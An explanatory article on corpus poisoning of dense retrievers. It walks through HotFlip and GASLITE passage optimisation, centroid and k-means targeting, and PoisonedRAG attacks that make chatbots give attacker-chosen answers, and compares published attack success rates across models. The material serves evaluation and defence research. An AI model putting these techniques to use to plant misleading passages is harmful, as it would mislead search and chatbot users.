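# Comparing the adversarial robustness of retrievers fairly across embedding models

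## How embedding search works and how planted passages are tested

Embedding search, also known as dense retrieval, finds text by comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers. A neural network turns each passage in a collection into a vector and does the same with a user's query. The search then returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Search engines work this way, and so do chatbots that look up documents before they answer. Embedding search can find a passage that answers a question in different vocabulary, which keyword search tends to miss because it matches words.

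Anyone can add text to many of these collections, though, including Wikipedia and Reddit. Someone who adds a handful of specially built passages can make the search return them for unrelated questions. Several research groups have measured how easily this happens with different models, and their figures disagree widely. Interpreting those figures requires knowing how the search ranks passages and what the tests count.

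### From text to a ranked list

The network is the *retriever*, or embedding model, and the collection it searches is the *corpus*. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oguz and colleagues, 2020) set out a design in which a passage encoder converts the whole corpus into vectors ahead of time and stores them in an index. When a question arrives, a query encoder converts it into a vector with the same number of components, and the software returns the *k* passages whose vectors are most similar to it. The vectors of early models typically have 768 components, while several of the models tested in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) use 4,096.

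Only the query has to pass through the encoder at search time, so search stays fast even over millions of passages. Adding a passage takes only one run of the encoder and one new row in the index, with no retraining.

"Similarity" has two common definitions. The dot product multiplies two vectors component by component and adds up the results. Cosine similarity takes that sum and divides it by the lengths of both vectors, so that only the angle between them counts. (Length here is geometric, the square root of the sum of the squared components. It is also called the *embedding norm*.)

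The two can disagree about which passage comes first. Put a query at (1, 0), one passage at (0.8, 0.6) and another at (3, 4):

| Passage vector | Length | Dot product with (1, 0) | Cosine with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

The long vector ranks first under the dot product and second under cosine. Even if the query moves to (0.8, 0.6), exactly where the short vector sits, the dot product still retrieves the long vector's passage first. Cosine now scores the short vector 1 and the long one 0.96, while the dot product scores them 1 and 4.8.

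The choice of similarity function often matters little for ordinary search, but not always. Karpukhin and colleagues found that other functions performed about as well as the dot product, which they chose because it was simpler. In *BEIR*, a benchmark that gathers many retrieval datasets in one format, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) trained the same network twice on the same data and changed only the similarity function. The dot-product copy favoured longer documents, whose vectors tend to be longer, and the cosine copy favoured shorter ones. On a collection of COVID-19 papers, where about a quarter of the entries were titles without abstracts, the dot-product copy scored 15.3 points higher.

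Under the dot product, an attacker can also raise a passage's score by making its vector longer. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, point out that no single passage can lie at a small angle to a wide range of queries, so the attacker should mainly try to increase the vector's length. This doesn't work against cosine similarity, which ignores length. Seven of the eight dense retrievers in the 2026 study by Li and colleagues use cosine. The eighth, Contriever, dates from 2022, uses the dot product and appears in nearly every test of this kind. Comparing it with the newer models therefore also compares two similarity functions.

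### Poisoning the corpus, not the model

*Corpus poisoning* means adding crafted passages, called *adversarial passages*, to the corpus so that the retriever returns them for queries the attacker chooses. The *poisoning budget* is the number of adversarial passages the attacker may add.

Corpus poisoning differs from training-data poisoning, in which the attacker adds bad examples to a model's training data and so corrupts its weights. In corpus poisoning, as Zhong and colleagues stress, the retriever is unchanged. The planted passages affect search results only while they are in the index, so deleting them ends the attack. A different retriever run over the same poisoned corpus may never return them.

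What counts as success depends on whose queries the attacker is after. The *target query distribution* is the population of queries for which the planted passages should appear. It might be one known question, or everything people ask about a certain public figure, or all the traffic of a general search engine. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, write the attacker's goal as a probability over that population. With *D* for the target distribution, *C* for the corpus, *S* for the set of planted passages and *b* for the budget, the attacker looks for the *S* that maximises

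Pr(*q* drawn from *D*) [ some member of *S* is in Top-*k*(*q*, *C* ∪ *S*) ], with |*S*| ≤ *b*.

To test planted passages, an evaluator mixes them into the corpus, searches it with a randomly drawn query, and checks whether any of them appear in the first *k* results.

*Attack success rate at k* estimates this probability as the share of test queries for which at least one adversarial passage is among the first *k* results. Ben-Tov and Sharif call it appeared@k and mostly set *k* to 10, the usual length of a first page of Google results. Zhong and colleagues use 20. For the same attack, the rate at 20 can't be lower than the rate at 10 and may be much higher. The measure is also blunt, because it counts a planted passage in last place the same as one in first place and doesn't measure whether the right answer is still on the page.

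The test queries should be *held-out queries*, drawn from the target distribution but not used to build the attack, unless the attacker is targeting a fixed list of known queries. Otherwise the rate would measure how well the attacker fitted passages to queries they already had, rather than how often those passages are retrieved for new users' queries, which is the attacker's goal.

### Why the average query becomes the target

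No attacker can maximise that probability directly, so Ben-Tov and Sharif take a few steps to turn it into an objective that a computer can optimise, with a compromise at each step.

The attacker has only a sample of queries from the distribution *D*, so the probability is replaced by the share of sampled queries on which the attack succeeds. With a budget of one passage, the attack succeeds on a query if the passage's similarity to that query exceeds a threshold, the score of the passage that would otherwise have ranked *k*-th. But Ben-Tov and Sharif assume an attacker who cannot read the corpus and so doesn't know the thresholds. Success on each query is also all or nothing, so most small edits to the passage change no result and give an optimiser no gradient to follow.

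So they drop the thresholds and maximise the average similarity between the passage and the sampled queries. That average simplifies. For query vectors *q*₁ to *q*ₙ and a passage vector *p*,

(*q*₁·*p* + … + *q*ₙ·*p*) / *n* = ((*q*₁ + … + *q*ₙ) / *n*) · *p*.

The right-hand side contains only one query vector, the average of them all, called the *centroid*. For example, queries at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have dot products of 3 and 4 with a passage at (3, 4), which average 3.5. The centroid is (0.5, 0.5), and its dot product with the passage is also 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. An attacker can therefore aim at one point instead of thousands of separate queries. The same algebra applies to cosine similarity once every vector has been scaled to length 1.

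Dropping the thresholds can favor a passage that enters fewer result lists, as the same two queries show. Suppose the retriever uses cosine similarity and a passage needs a similarity of 0.8 to enter either list. A passage that points along the centroid has the highest possible average similarity, about 0.71 to each query, but it enters neither list, so its success rate is zero. A passage at (1, 0) has similarities of 1 and 0, which average 0.5, but it enters one of the two lists, so its success rate is 50%.

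Ben-Tov and Sharif write that fully maximising the average guarantees a place in the top *k*. That can only hold where the target queries lie close together, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the centroid may not be the best vector for the attack in general. The centroid is a good guide on narrow topics, though. When they optimised single passages against queries about one subject at a time (Harry Potter, mortgages, golf and so on), similarity to the centroid and success on held-out queries rose together during optimisation.

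### Several passages, several groups

With two passages, the example above is easy to solve by placing one at each query. With thousands of queries and only 50 passages, the attacker has to decide which queries each passage should target. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best division is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their proof shows that a method for finding it would also solve set cover, the classic problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

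The usual substitute is k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that splits a set of vectors into a chosen number of groups so that each vector lies near its group's average, or centroid. The *k* in its name is unrelated to the *k* in top-*k*. The attacker sets the number of groups to as many as the budget allows and builds one passage aimed at each centroid. Zhong and colleagues introduced this method for corpus poisoning, and most later tests have used it too.

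There is some reason to think k-means is a good way to divide the queries. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their dot product, so k-means, which keeps distances within a group small, also keeps similarities within it high. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared k-means with other clustering methods and with greedy set-cover algorithms, some of which had access to the corpus. K-means did best overall, although on some models a greedy method did better by roughly half a percentage point with fewer than about 100 passages. Dividing the queries this way adds another approximation to the test, though apparently a small one.

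### From a vector back to text

So far the attacker has only a vector, but a planted passage must be text, and no formula turns a vector back into words. Retrievers read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 in BERT-family models. A 50-token passage therefore has about 1.5 million variants that differ from it in a single token. Running the retriever on all of them to choose one change is impractical.

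The way around this comes from work on text classifiers. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for finding the smallest edits that make a classifier go wrong. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" made the classifier move a news item about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. The method uses the *gradient*, the set of slopes that describe how a model's output responds to a tiny change in each part of its input. One forward and one backward pass through the network give an estimate of the effect of every possible swap. The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line around the current text, so it is often wrong in detail, but it is good enough to draw up a shortlist of swaps.

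Zhong and colleagues turned this into an attack on retrievers, and Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) list its steps in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The search starts from a random passage in the corpus. At each step it picks a random token position, uses the gradient to shortlist 100 replacements, measures the true similarity for each, and keeps the best one if it improves on the current text. The search runs for up to 5,000 steps. The resulting passage is mostly gibberish with a few words related to the topic. For example, a passage that Zhong and colleagues built for a group of basketball questions contains "rookie", "russell" and "bulls".

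Computing time limits what a test can cover. Li and colleagues needed about four hours on one graphics processor to make a single 50-token passage with the original code. Their 2025 version takes 15 minutes. It computes the average query vector for each batch once and targets that average, instead of working through the queries one by one.

HotFlip is a *white-box attack* because it needs the model's weights to compute gradients. Researchers choose this setting to find out the worst that could happen to a model. But the search follows approximate gradients from a random start and may stall well short of the centroid. A high success rate proves that damaging passages exist for that model. They may also exist when the rate is low, since a different or longer search might have found them.

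### The datasets

Five datasets recur in the comparisons. The counts are those of Thakur and colleagues, who distribute all five in the same format.

| Dataset | Passages in corpus | Test queries | Average words per query | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Natural Questions) | 2,681,468 | 3,452 | 9 | Google search questions, answers in Wikipedia |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 6,980 | 6 | Bing search queries, answers from the web |
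| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 7,405 | 18 | Questions that need several Wikipedia passages |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 648 | 11 | Questions about investment, answers from an online forum |
| ArguAna | 8,674 | 1,406 | 193 | Given an argument, find the best counterargument |

MS MARCO is a thousand times as large as ArguAna, so planting ten passages adds one for roughly every 870 real passages in ArguAna and one for every 880,000 in MS MARCO. Most retrievers were also trained on MS MARCO's training queries, and Ben-Tov and Sharif expect an attack to be harder on data similar to what a model was trained on. Of the nine models in their main comparison, only the original Contriever was not trained on MS MARCO.

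The retriever is only one term in the attacker's objective. Whoever runs the test also chooses the target queries, the corpus, the budget, *k*, and the search procedure that generates the passages. Suppose one publication reports an attack success rate of 80% for model A, and another reports 5% for model B. On the NQ test questions, that would be about 2,760 poisoned result lists for A and 170 for B. Model B may be that much harder to attack, but other differences between the two tests could also have produced the gap.

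## The 2023 comparison of five retrievers and its 2025 repetition

Most later tests build on a comparison that Zhong and colleagues presented in December 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They attacked five retrievers with the same method, passage length and numbers of planted passages. With 50 planted passages, the attack succeeded on 99.4% of the NQ test questions for the model that was easiest to attack and 18.8% for the hardest. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) repeated the experiment. Most of their figures matched the originals, but those for one model differed greatly, and the repetition showed how much a result can depend on settings that rarely appear in a results table.

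### Five models under one attack

Contriever, the easiest target, learned to match texts without labelled examples. Contriever-ms is the same network after further training on MS MARCO, where human annotators marked which passages answer which questions. DPR-nq and DPR-mul are two versions of the model Karpukhin and colleagues introduced in 2020, one trained on NQ and the other on several datasets. ANCE also learned from labelled pairs of questions and passages. Zhong and colleagues scored all five with the dot product, so the similarity function can't explain the differences between them, and the comparison provides no evidence about cosine models.

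They built 1, 10 or 50 passages of 50 tokens each from the training questions (132,803 for NQ and 532,761 for MS MARCO), using 5,000 HotFlip steps per passage. The table gives the percentage attack success rate at 20 on held-out test questions.

| Retriever | 1 passage, NQ | 1 passage, MS MARCO | 10 passages, NQ | 10 passages, MS MARCO | 50 passages, NQ | 50 passages, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
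| Contriever | 84.2 | 75.2 | 98.1 | 92.2 | 99.4 | 98.6 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 | 2.4 | 52.5 | 20.9 | 80.9 | 34.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 2.3 | 34.3 | 11.6 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 16.3 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 18.8 | 13.9 |

On Contriever, a single gibberish passage among 2.7 million real ones ranked in the top 20 for about 2,900 NQ questions. The single-passage results understate how vulnerable the other four models are. With one passage, the attack succeeded on at most 2.4% of questions for each of them, but with 500 passages, still under 0.02% of the corpus, it succeeded on at least half of the NQ test questions for every model.

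The order of the models also depends on the dataset. With 50 passages, ANCE is easier to attack than both DPR models on NQ and harder than both on MS MARCO.

Zhong and colleagues also tried two other kinds of search on NQ. One was ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for every token instead of one for the whole passage, and scores a passage by adding up the best match for each token of the query. Fifty adversarial passages succeeded on 11.5% of questions at the usual length of 50 tokens, and on 20.1% at 250 tokens. Zhong and colleagues think changing one token affects ColBERT's score less because many vectors contribute to it.

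Passage length made much less difference on Contriever-ms. Fifty passages of 10 tokens succeeded on 63.5% of questions, and passages of 20, 50 and 100 tokens all succeeded on between 79% and 82%. A 50-token limit for both retrievers therefore treats them unequally, because it weakens the attack on ColBERT but not on Contriever-ms.

The other system was BM25, the standard formula for keyword search. It has no gradients, but an attacker can search for the words that give a passage the highest total BM25 score over a group of questions. This search produced text such as the word "what" repeated 50 times. Fifty passages built this way never reached the top 20, and neither did the passages built for Contriever. This result is reassuring only against an attacker who targets thousands of unknown questions. An attacker who targets one known question can raise a passage's BM25 score by copying the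 question's words into it.

### The row that did not reproduce

Li and colleagues ran both the original code and their own faster version with five random seeds, except that they ran the original code with 50 passages only once. (A seed fixes the random choices in a run, so changing it shows how much the result depends on luck.) At four hours per passage, that run takes about 200 hours on a graphics processor for each model and dataset. They also added two retrievers, TAS-B and Dragon+, for separate tests of passages moved between models and of an attacker with no sample queries.

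Agreement was mostly close. For Contriever with 10 passages on NQ, for example, the 2023 figure was 98.1% and the 2025 figure 96.9%. Contriever-ms was the exception, with higher rates in all six of its cells:

| Contriever-ms | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NQ, 1 passage | 0.5% | 48.4% |
| MS MARCO, 50 passages | 34.9% | 95.3% |

Li and colleagues suspected a typo in the 2023 table. They emailed its authors and got no reply, so the suspicion is unconfirmed.

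A single mistyped number can't explain both gaps, because they are in different datasets and at different budgets. At least one figure in the row, the 80.9% for 50 passages on NQ, also looks like a real measurement. It appears again in the 2023 paper's test of passage lengths, where it falls between 81.6% for 20 tokens and 79.2% for 100. An unlucky run might explain 0.5% with a single passage, but it is a poor explanation for 34.9% with 50 passages, since most of the 50 separate searches would have had to go badly. Perhaps the code or the copy of the model behind that row differed from what was later released, but there is no direct evidence for that either.

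A separate rerun doesn't settle the matter. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, attacked the same five retrievers with HotFlip and got 58.4% for Contriever-ms with one passage on NQ, much nearer to 48.4% than to 0.5%. But they cut the corpus to 10,000 randomly chosen passages, so a planted passage had to outrank far fewer others. They also used 30 tokens and 2,000 steps. In their test ANCE rose too, from 1.0% in 2023 to 65.7%, and nobody suspects that the 1.0% was a typo. The smaller corpus could also have produced most of the rise for Contriever-ms.

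The discrepancy matters because Contriever and Contriever-ms are the closest to a controlled comparison in the table, being the same network without and with an extra round of training on labelled data. In the 2023 figures for a single passage on NQ, that training cut the success rate from 84.2% to 0.5%, which would make it a very strong protection. If the correct figure for Contriever-ms is 48.4%, the training cut the success rate by less than half. With 50 passages on MS MARCO, the gap between the two models shrinks from 64 percentage points to about 3.

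Zhong and colleagues wrote that supervised retrievers, which are trained on labelled pairs, "appear harder to attack". The DPR and ANCE results still fit that description. But those models differ from Contriever in more than their use of labels, so their results are weaker evidence about the effect of labels.

### Settings behind the numbers

HotFlip starts from a random passage, so two runs on the same model can give quite different results. Li and colleagues found high variance with a budget of one passage and traced it to this random start. The reported rate then depends on a single search, whereas with 50 passages, good and bad searches partly even out.

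Su and colleagues ran HotFlip four times against Contriever-ms with one passage on MS MARCO. The runs averaged 22.7%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, so a single run could easily have given 11% or 35%. The 2023 table has no standard deviations, so its single-passage columns deserve the least trust.

Zhong and colleagues tested one alternative starting point. When they began from 50 blank placeholder tokens instead of a real passage, attack success on Contriever with 10 passages on NQ fell from 98.1% to 95.8%. This small drop is only weak evidence that the starting text hardly matters, because they tested it on the model that is easiest to attack, with enough passages that the attack already succeeded on nearly every question. A poor starting text could make a much larger difference on a model like Contriever-ms.

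The number of steps is another choice that is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues ran the search on Contriever-ms with NQ questions for 20,000 steps, four times the usual 5,000, and success was still rising at the end. In a 50-token passage, 5,000 steps visit each position about 100 times, but many of those visits achieve little. Su and colleagues found that the replacement with the best gradient estimate was actually the best one just 9% of the time. In the 2023 code, each step also uses a batch of only 64 questions, so a change that helps with those can hurt with the rest.

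A 5,000-step figure therefore measures success partway through an attack's progress. Giving every model 5,000 steps equalises the effort but not the progress. If success on one model has levelled off by then while success on another is still rising, a longer run could change their order. The 2023 table does not show whether this applies to the DPR models and ANCE.

Even the same research group doesn't always get the same number. In their 2026 study of eight retrievers, Li and colleagues also attacked Contriever on NQ with 10 passages of 50 tokens and counted the first 20 results. They found 78.8%, with a standard deviation of 4 points over five seeds, compared with 96.9% in the 2025 repetition. Seeds alone are unlikely to explain the 18-point drop, so some other setting probably changed, though it isn't clear which.

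HotFlip edits a list of tokens, but an attacker can only submit text, which the retriever splits into tokens again, and the new tokens may not match the original ones. For instance, if the search places "gold" before the word ending "en", the text reads "golden", which the retriever may well treat as a single token with a different effect. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that the 2023 tests assumed the attacker could control the tokens directly.

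Ben-Tov and Sharif reran the 2023 attack with actual text, using one passage for each of 50 known queries and counting an attack as successful if its passage appeared in the first 10 results. It succeeded for all of the queries on ANCE but only 49% on Contriever, the reverse of the usual order. They attribute the failures mainly to tokens that changed when the passage was converted to text and back. Their own attack, which discards any token list that changes in this conversion, succeeded on every query for both models, so Contriever had not become safer.

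Finally, the passages behind the 2023 table are strings of tokens optimised only to rank high, whereas most attackers would want them to carry a message. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of adding a message on Contriever by fixing the opening of each passage to a conspiracy claim about chemtrails and optimising only the tokens after it. On NQ, the success rate fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage, and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. The ten-passage rate is still alarming, since a user would meet the claim within two or three searches, but a single passage usually failed even on the weakest model in the table.

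### How Contriever became the usual target

Contriever gave the most dramatic figures in 2023, and Zhong and colleagues used it for most of their follow-up experiments. Researchers then used it in work on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a chatbot answers from passages that a retriever has found. An influential example is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an attack that plants five passages for each of 100 known questions so that the chatbot gives a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. By default, *PoisonedRAG* uses Contriever on NQ with the dot product, and it cites earlier studies, including that of Zhong and colleagues, for this choice of similarity. The only other retrievers it covers are Contriever-ms and ANCE.

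Papers published in 2026 still use the older retrievers. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), an attack published in May, uses Contriever as its main retriever and rebuilds all the rival attacks to run on it. *GuardRAG* (2026), a defence published in October, uses the same three retrievers as *PoisonedRAG*, with Contriever as the default, although its chatbots, which include GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, are several generations newer. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026), a November attack on systems that sort the results a second time, uses Contriever and ANCE, with BM25 in an appendix.

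Contriever is worth keeping in a test because real systems may well depend on it and because a shared target makes it easier to compare new attacks with old ones. By August 2024, people had downloaded it about 61 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Relying on it becomes a problem when it is the only target, or when the only other targets are two more dot-product models.

For one thing, Contriever is so easy to attack that it barely separates good attacks from bad ones. Su and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which token replacements to try: at random, with HotFlip, and with their own method, AGGD, which considers every position in the passage at each step instead of one random position. These are their success rates with one passage on NQ, in the corpus of 10,000:

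| Choice of replacements | Contriever | Contriever-ms | ANCE | DPR-mul | DPR-nq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.2% | 32.5% | 31.0% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| HotFlip | 91.1% | 58.4% | 65.7% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| AGGD | 92.5% | 63.5% | 80.9% | 6.9% | 2.2% |

On Contriever, blind trial and error succeeds on four questions out of five, and AGGD beats HotFlip by about one point. On ANCE, AGGD wins by 15 points. A researcher who tested only Contriever would have seen almost no benefit from AGGD. The DPR models are just as uninformative at this budget, because they are too hard to attack rather than too easy. Contriever isn't always the easiest target, since AGGD reached 93.6% on ANCE and 85.5% on Contriever on MS MARCO.

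Defences raise a similar problem. Much of Contriever's weakness comes from passages with unusually long vectors, so limiting vector length can look like an excellent defence when tested on Contriever, but it would do nothing for a retriever that uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

Two extra retrievers also help little if the task is too easy. In the simpler version of the *PoisonedRAG* attack, each planted passage opens with the target question, word for word, and continues with a made-up text on the same subject. Any decent retriever should rank such a passage highly, and the chatbot gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the NQ questions with Contriever, 96% with Contriever-ms and 95% with ANCE. The choice of retriever mattered much more when Ben-Tov and Sharif attached a known question to an unrelated toxic statement. That passage made the top 10 for 96% of queries on Contriever,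 31% on ANCE and 33% on MiniLM, a small and very popular cosine model.

Ben-Tov and Sharif call Contriever "abnormally vulnerable" and unrepresentative of other retrievers, and suspect that this is partly because it was not trained on MS MARCO. Contriever is also much worse at ordinary search on MS MARCO. It scores 20.6 on nDCG@10, a standard measure from 0 to 100 that rewards ranking the right passages near the top, while the other eight models in their comparison score between 36 and 42. So testing only Contriever on MS MARCO measures the security of a model that few people would choose for searching that dataset.

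Newer models widen the gap further. In the 2026 study by Li and colleagues, an attack with 50 passages succeeded on 89% to 99% of test questions with Contriever, depending on the dataset, and on 0% to 55% with the seven other retrievers. An attack that nearly always works on Contriever may thus fail completely on a current model, although a low success rate under one attack doesn't prove that a stronger one would fail too. Ben-Tov and Sharif designed their comparison with both gaps in mind, building a stronger attack and running it on nine retrievers, five of which use cosine similarity.

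## Nine retrievers tested against three kinds of target queries

Ben-Tov and Sharif presented their comparison in October 2025 at CCS, a computer security conference. They ran one attack on nine retrievers in three tests, which differ mainly in what the attacker knows about users' queries. In the *known-query test* the attacker knows the exact query, in the *concept test* only its subject, and in the *broad test* almost nothing. The attack succeeded on every known query against all nine retrievers. In the broad test, it succeeded on fewer than 1% of queries against two of the retrievers, even when the attacker used a hundred passages.

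### One attack, nine models

Their attack, GASLITE, builds on HotFlip but works on 20 token positions per step instead of one. It also averages the gradient over 50 slightly altered copies of the text, which makes the shortlist of replacement tokens more reliable. Unlike the passages behind the 2023 table, each GASLITE passage starts with a fixed message that the attacker chooses, followed by 100 tokens that the search can change.

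All nine models are free to download. Eight have between 109 and 125 million parameters, and MiniLM has 23 million. Two of the eight, aMPNet and mMPNet, start from the same pretrained network but differ in their later training and their similarity function. In all three tests, each retriever searches the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. The table gives GASLITE's attack success rate at 10, in percent.

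| Retriever | Similarity | Known query, 1 passage | Concept, 1 passage | Concept, 10 passages | Broad, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 93.6 |
| Contriever-ms | dot product | 100 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 53.9 |
| Arctic | cosine | 100 | 51.4 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| E5 | cosine | 100 | 42.6 | 70.4 | 9.5 |
| ANCE | dot product | 100 | 29.2 | 61.0 | 12.9 |
| mMPNet | dot product | 100 | 24.7 | 55.6 | 5.7 |
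| GTR-T5 | cosine | 100 | 17.0 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| MiniLM | cosine | 100 | 12.4 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| aMPNet | cosine | 100 | 5.0 | 26.5 | 0.5 |

### One known query

For the known-query test, Ben-Tov and Sharif drew 50 random queries from MS MARCO and built one passage for each, containing an unrelated toxic statement. (Most of the published percentages are multiples of 1/51, so there were probably 51 queries.) The toxic statement alone never reached the top 10. With GASLITE's tokens appended, the passage ranked first for every query on every model.

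That is bad news for anyone who runs a search system, but it doesn't help them choose a model, because a retriever on which the attack barely succeeds scores 100%, the same as one on which it succeeds easily. Counting only first-place rankings doesn't separate them either.

Similarity scores can't break the tie, because the same score can correspond to different ranks on different models. On E5, the toxic statement alone has an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with the target query but never reaches the top 10. On MiniLM, a passage that contains the statement and a copy of the query averages only 0.62 but reaches the top 10 a third of the time.

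### Unseen queries on one subject

The concept test needs subjects that people often search for. Ben-Tov and Sharif listed the nouns in MS MARCO's queries, dropped the rare ones and picked eight moderately common ones: Potter, iPhone, vaccine, sandwich, flower, mortgage, Boston and golf. They deliberately chose a simple method because most of the retrievers are built on BERT, and using a BERT model to choose the subjects might have biased the test.

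The attacker gets half of the queries on a subject and builds 1, 5 or 10 passages from them. The other half are the test queries. The message is a short negative statement about the subject, for example that Harry Potter doesn't deserve his fame.

A held-out query can still be almost the same as one the attacker has, especially if it is popular, such as the price of an iPhone X. To see how much this mattered, Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the measurement on the 30% of held-out queries least similar to any of the attacker's. Success fell from 64% to 57% for iPhone and from 72% to 59% for mortgage, so near-duplicates explain only a modest part of the attack's success.

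With ten passages, the average success rate exceeds 50% for six of the nine models. The rates range from 27% to 100%, which is wide enough to distinguish most of the models. Contriever and Contriever-ms are the exceptions, because a single passage already succeeds on nearly every query for both.

Results also depend on the subject. With ten passages, the other seven models have standard deviations of 8 to 15 points across the eight subjects, so a test on a single subject could easily put a model well above or below its average. Some test sets are also small. Half of the sandwich queries is only 58 queries, so each one changes the rate by almost two points.

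The concept test also depends on a small *k*. With ten planted passages, nearly every query on every model has at least one of them in its first 100 results, so at *k* = 100 the concept test would be as useless for ranking models as the known-query test.

### Unseen queries on any subject

In the broad test, the attacker gets a random 5% of MS MARCO's training queries, about 25,000 on all subjects. The attack is then tested on all 6,980 evaluation queries. GASLITE had essentially no success on most models with one passage, and its success rates on most of them were still low with 100.

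Ben-Tov and Sharif summarise the result as 5% to 20% for most models, but only four of the nine fall in that range. Contriever and Contriever-ms are far above it, and GTR-T5, MiniLM and aMPNet are below it.

The models rank in almost the same order with one passage as with ten, despite the much lower rates. The order is identical in the concept test, and only E5 and ANCE swap places in the broad test. Either test would have been enough for a rough ranking.

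The gaps between the models change a great deal, however. MiniLM and aMPNet are 11 points apart in the concept test but only 0.4 points apart in the broad test, where about 66 of nearly 7,000 result lists were poisoned for MiniLM and about 35 for aMPNet. MiniLM's rate is still almost double aMPNet's, but both are so low that a reader of the table would probably treat the two models as equally safe. Ben-Tov and Sharif report no standard deviations for the broad test, so it's unclear how much such small figures would change in another run.

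At the other end of the table, Contriever and Contriever-ms differ by 40 points on the broad test but are indistinguishable on the concept test. The two tests are thus useful over different parts of the range, because scores on one cluster near the top of the scale and scores on the other cluster near the bottom.

A larger *k* raises the lowest rates. When Ben-Tov and Sharif counted the first 100 results in the broad test, the rate rose to 7.7% for MiniLM, 6.1% for aMPNet and 27.3% for GTR-T5, and the order of the nine models stayed the same.

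### What a weaker attack would have shown

Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran the 2023 attack on all nine models, using its original code. They gave it the same messages, 100 tokens and query grouping as GASLITE, plus access to the corpus, which GASLITE doesn't have. The comparison shows how much a ranking of models can depend on the attack used.

| Retriever | 2023 attack, known query | 2023 attack, concept, 1 passage | GASLITE, concept, 1 passage |
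|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 49.0% | 2.4% | 99.9% |
| Contriever-ms | 72.5% | 27.5% | 99.2% |
| Arctic | 100% | 16.4% | 51.4% |
| E5 | 35.3% | 17.4% | 42.6% |
| ANCE | 100% | 16.8% | 29.2% |
| mMPNet | 98.0% | 2.9% | 24.7% |
| GTR-T5 | 27.5% | 0.2% | 17.0% |
| MiniLM | 100% | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| aMPNet | 100% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

Choosing E5 over MiniLM because it better resists the 2023 attack would mean choosing the model that is more vulnerable to GASLITE on unseen queries about one subject. On known queries, the 2023 attack succeeds 35% of the time on E5 and every time on MiniLM, while GASLITE succeeds every time on both. On the unseen queries, GASLITE succeeds more than three times as often on E5 as on MiniLM with one passage, and nearly twice as often with ten.

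The stronger attack explains only part of the reversal. On concept queries, the 2023 attack also does better on E5 than on MiniLM, 17% against 8%. E5 seems safer only when the attack is weak and the query is known.

Contriever's ranking depends almost entirely on which attack is used. With one passage per concept, the 2023 attack succeeds on 2.4% of queries, which would make Contriever the third most resistant of the nine, but under GASLITE it is the least resistant. The naive method of filling the passage with the attacker's sample queries succeeded on 16% of Contriever's queries, far more than the 2023 attack. Copying queries also beat the 2023 attack on Arctic in the broad test, 8.0% to 2.1%.

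### Passages that change when written out

The 2023 attack has low rates on known queries mainly because tokens change when they are converted to text. In one example from Ben-Tov and Sharif, a passage contains the word pieces "di", "se", "rc" and "itia" in a row, which form "disercitia" as text. The retriever's tokeniser splits that string into "di", "ser", "cit" and "ia", and no text produces the original sequence.

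Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE without its check for such changes, attacking E5 with a single passage about Harry Potter. Success on the queries used to build the passage fell from 85% to 74%.

Yet E5 and MiniLM use the same tokeniser, so the vocabulary can't explain why the 2023 attack failed so much more often on E5. Part of the explanation may be that E5 gives fairly high scores even to unrelated texts. Real passages and failed attacks therefore get similar scores, and a small shortfall in similarity can make an attack fail. On E5, the 2023 attack's passages had an average similarity of 0.84 to the target query, below the 0.88 from copying the query. On MiniLM they averaged 0.96, against 0.62 for copying.

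The 2023 attack has another weakness when it has to produce text. Its passages are full of placeholder tokens that have a special meaning to the model, whereas GASLITE uses none. A careful search system would treat these tokens as ordinary characters if a user typed them in. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not take this precaution in their tests, so the 2023 attack might do even worse against a real system.

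Tokenisation explains only part of the 2023 attack's lower success rate. When Ben-Tov and Sharif fed its tokens straight into the models in the concept test, it succeeded more often, but still less often than GASLITE did with text. Computing time may also have held it back. Ben-Tov and Sharif allowed each attack 4,000 seconds per passage, a little over an hour, and the 2023 attack used all of it. In the 2025 repetition by Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, the original code needed about four hours for a passage half as long. The limit was fair in that both attacks had the same time, but it may have stopped some of the 2023 attack's searches well before they had finished improving.

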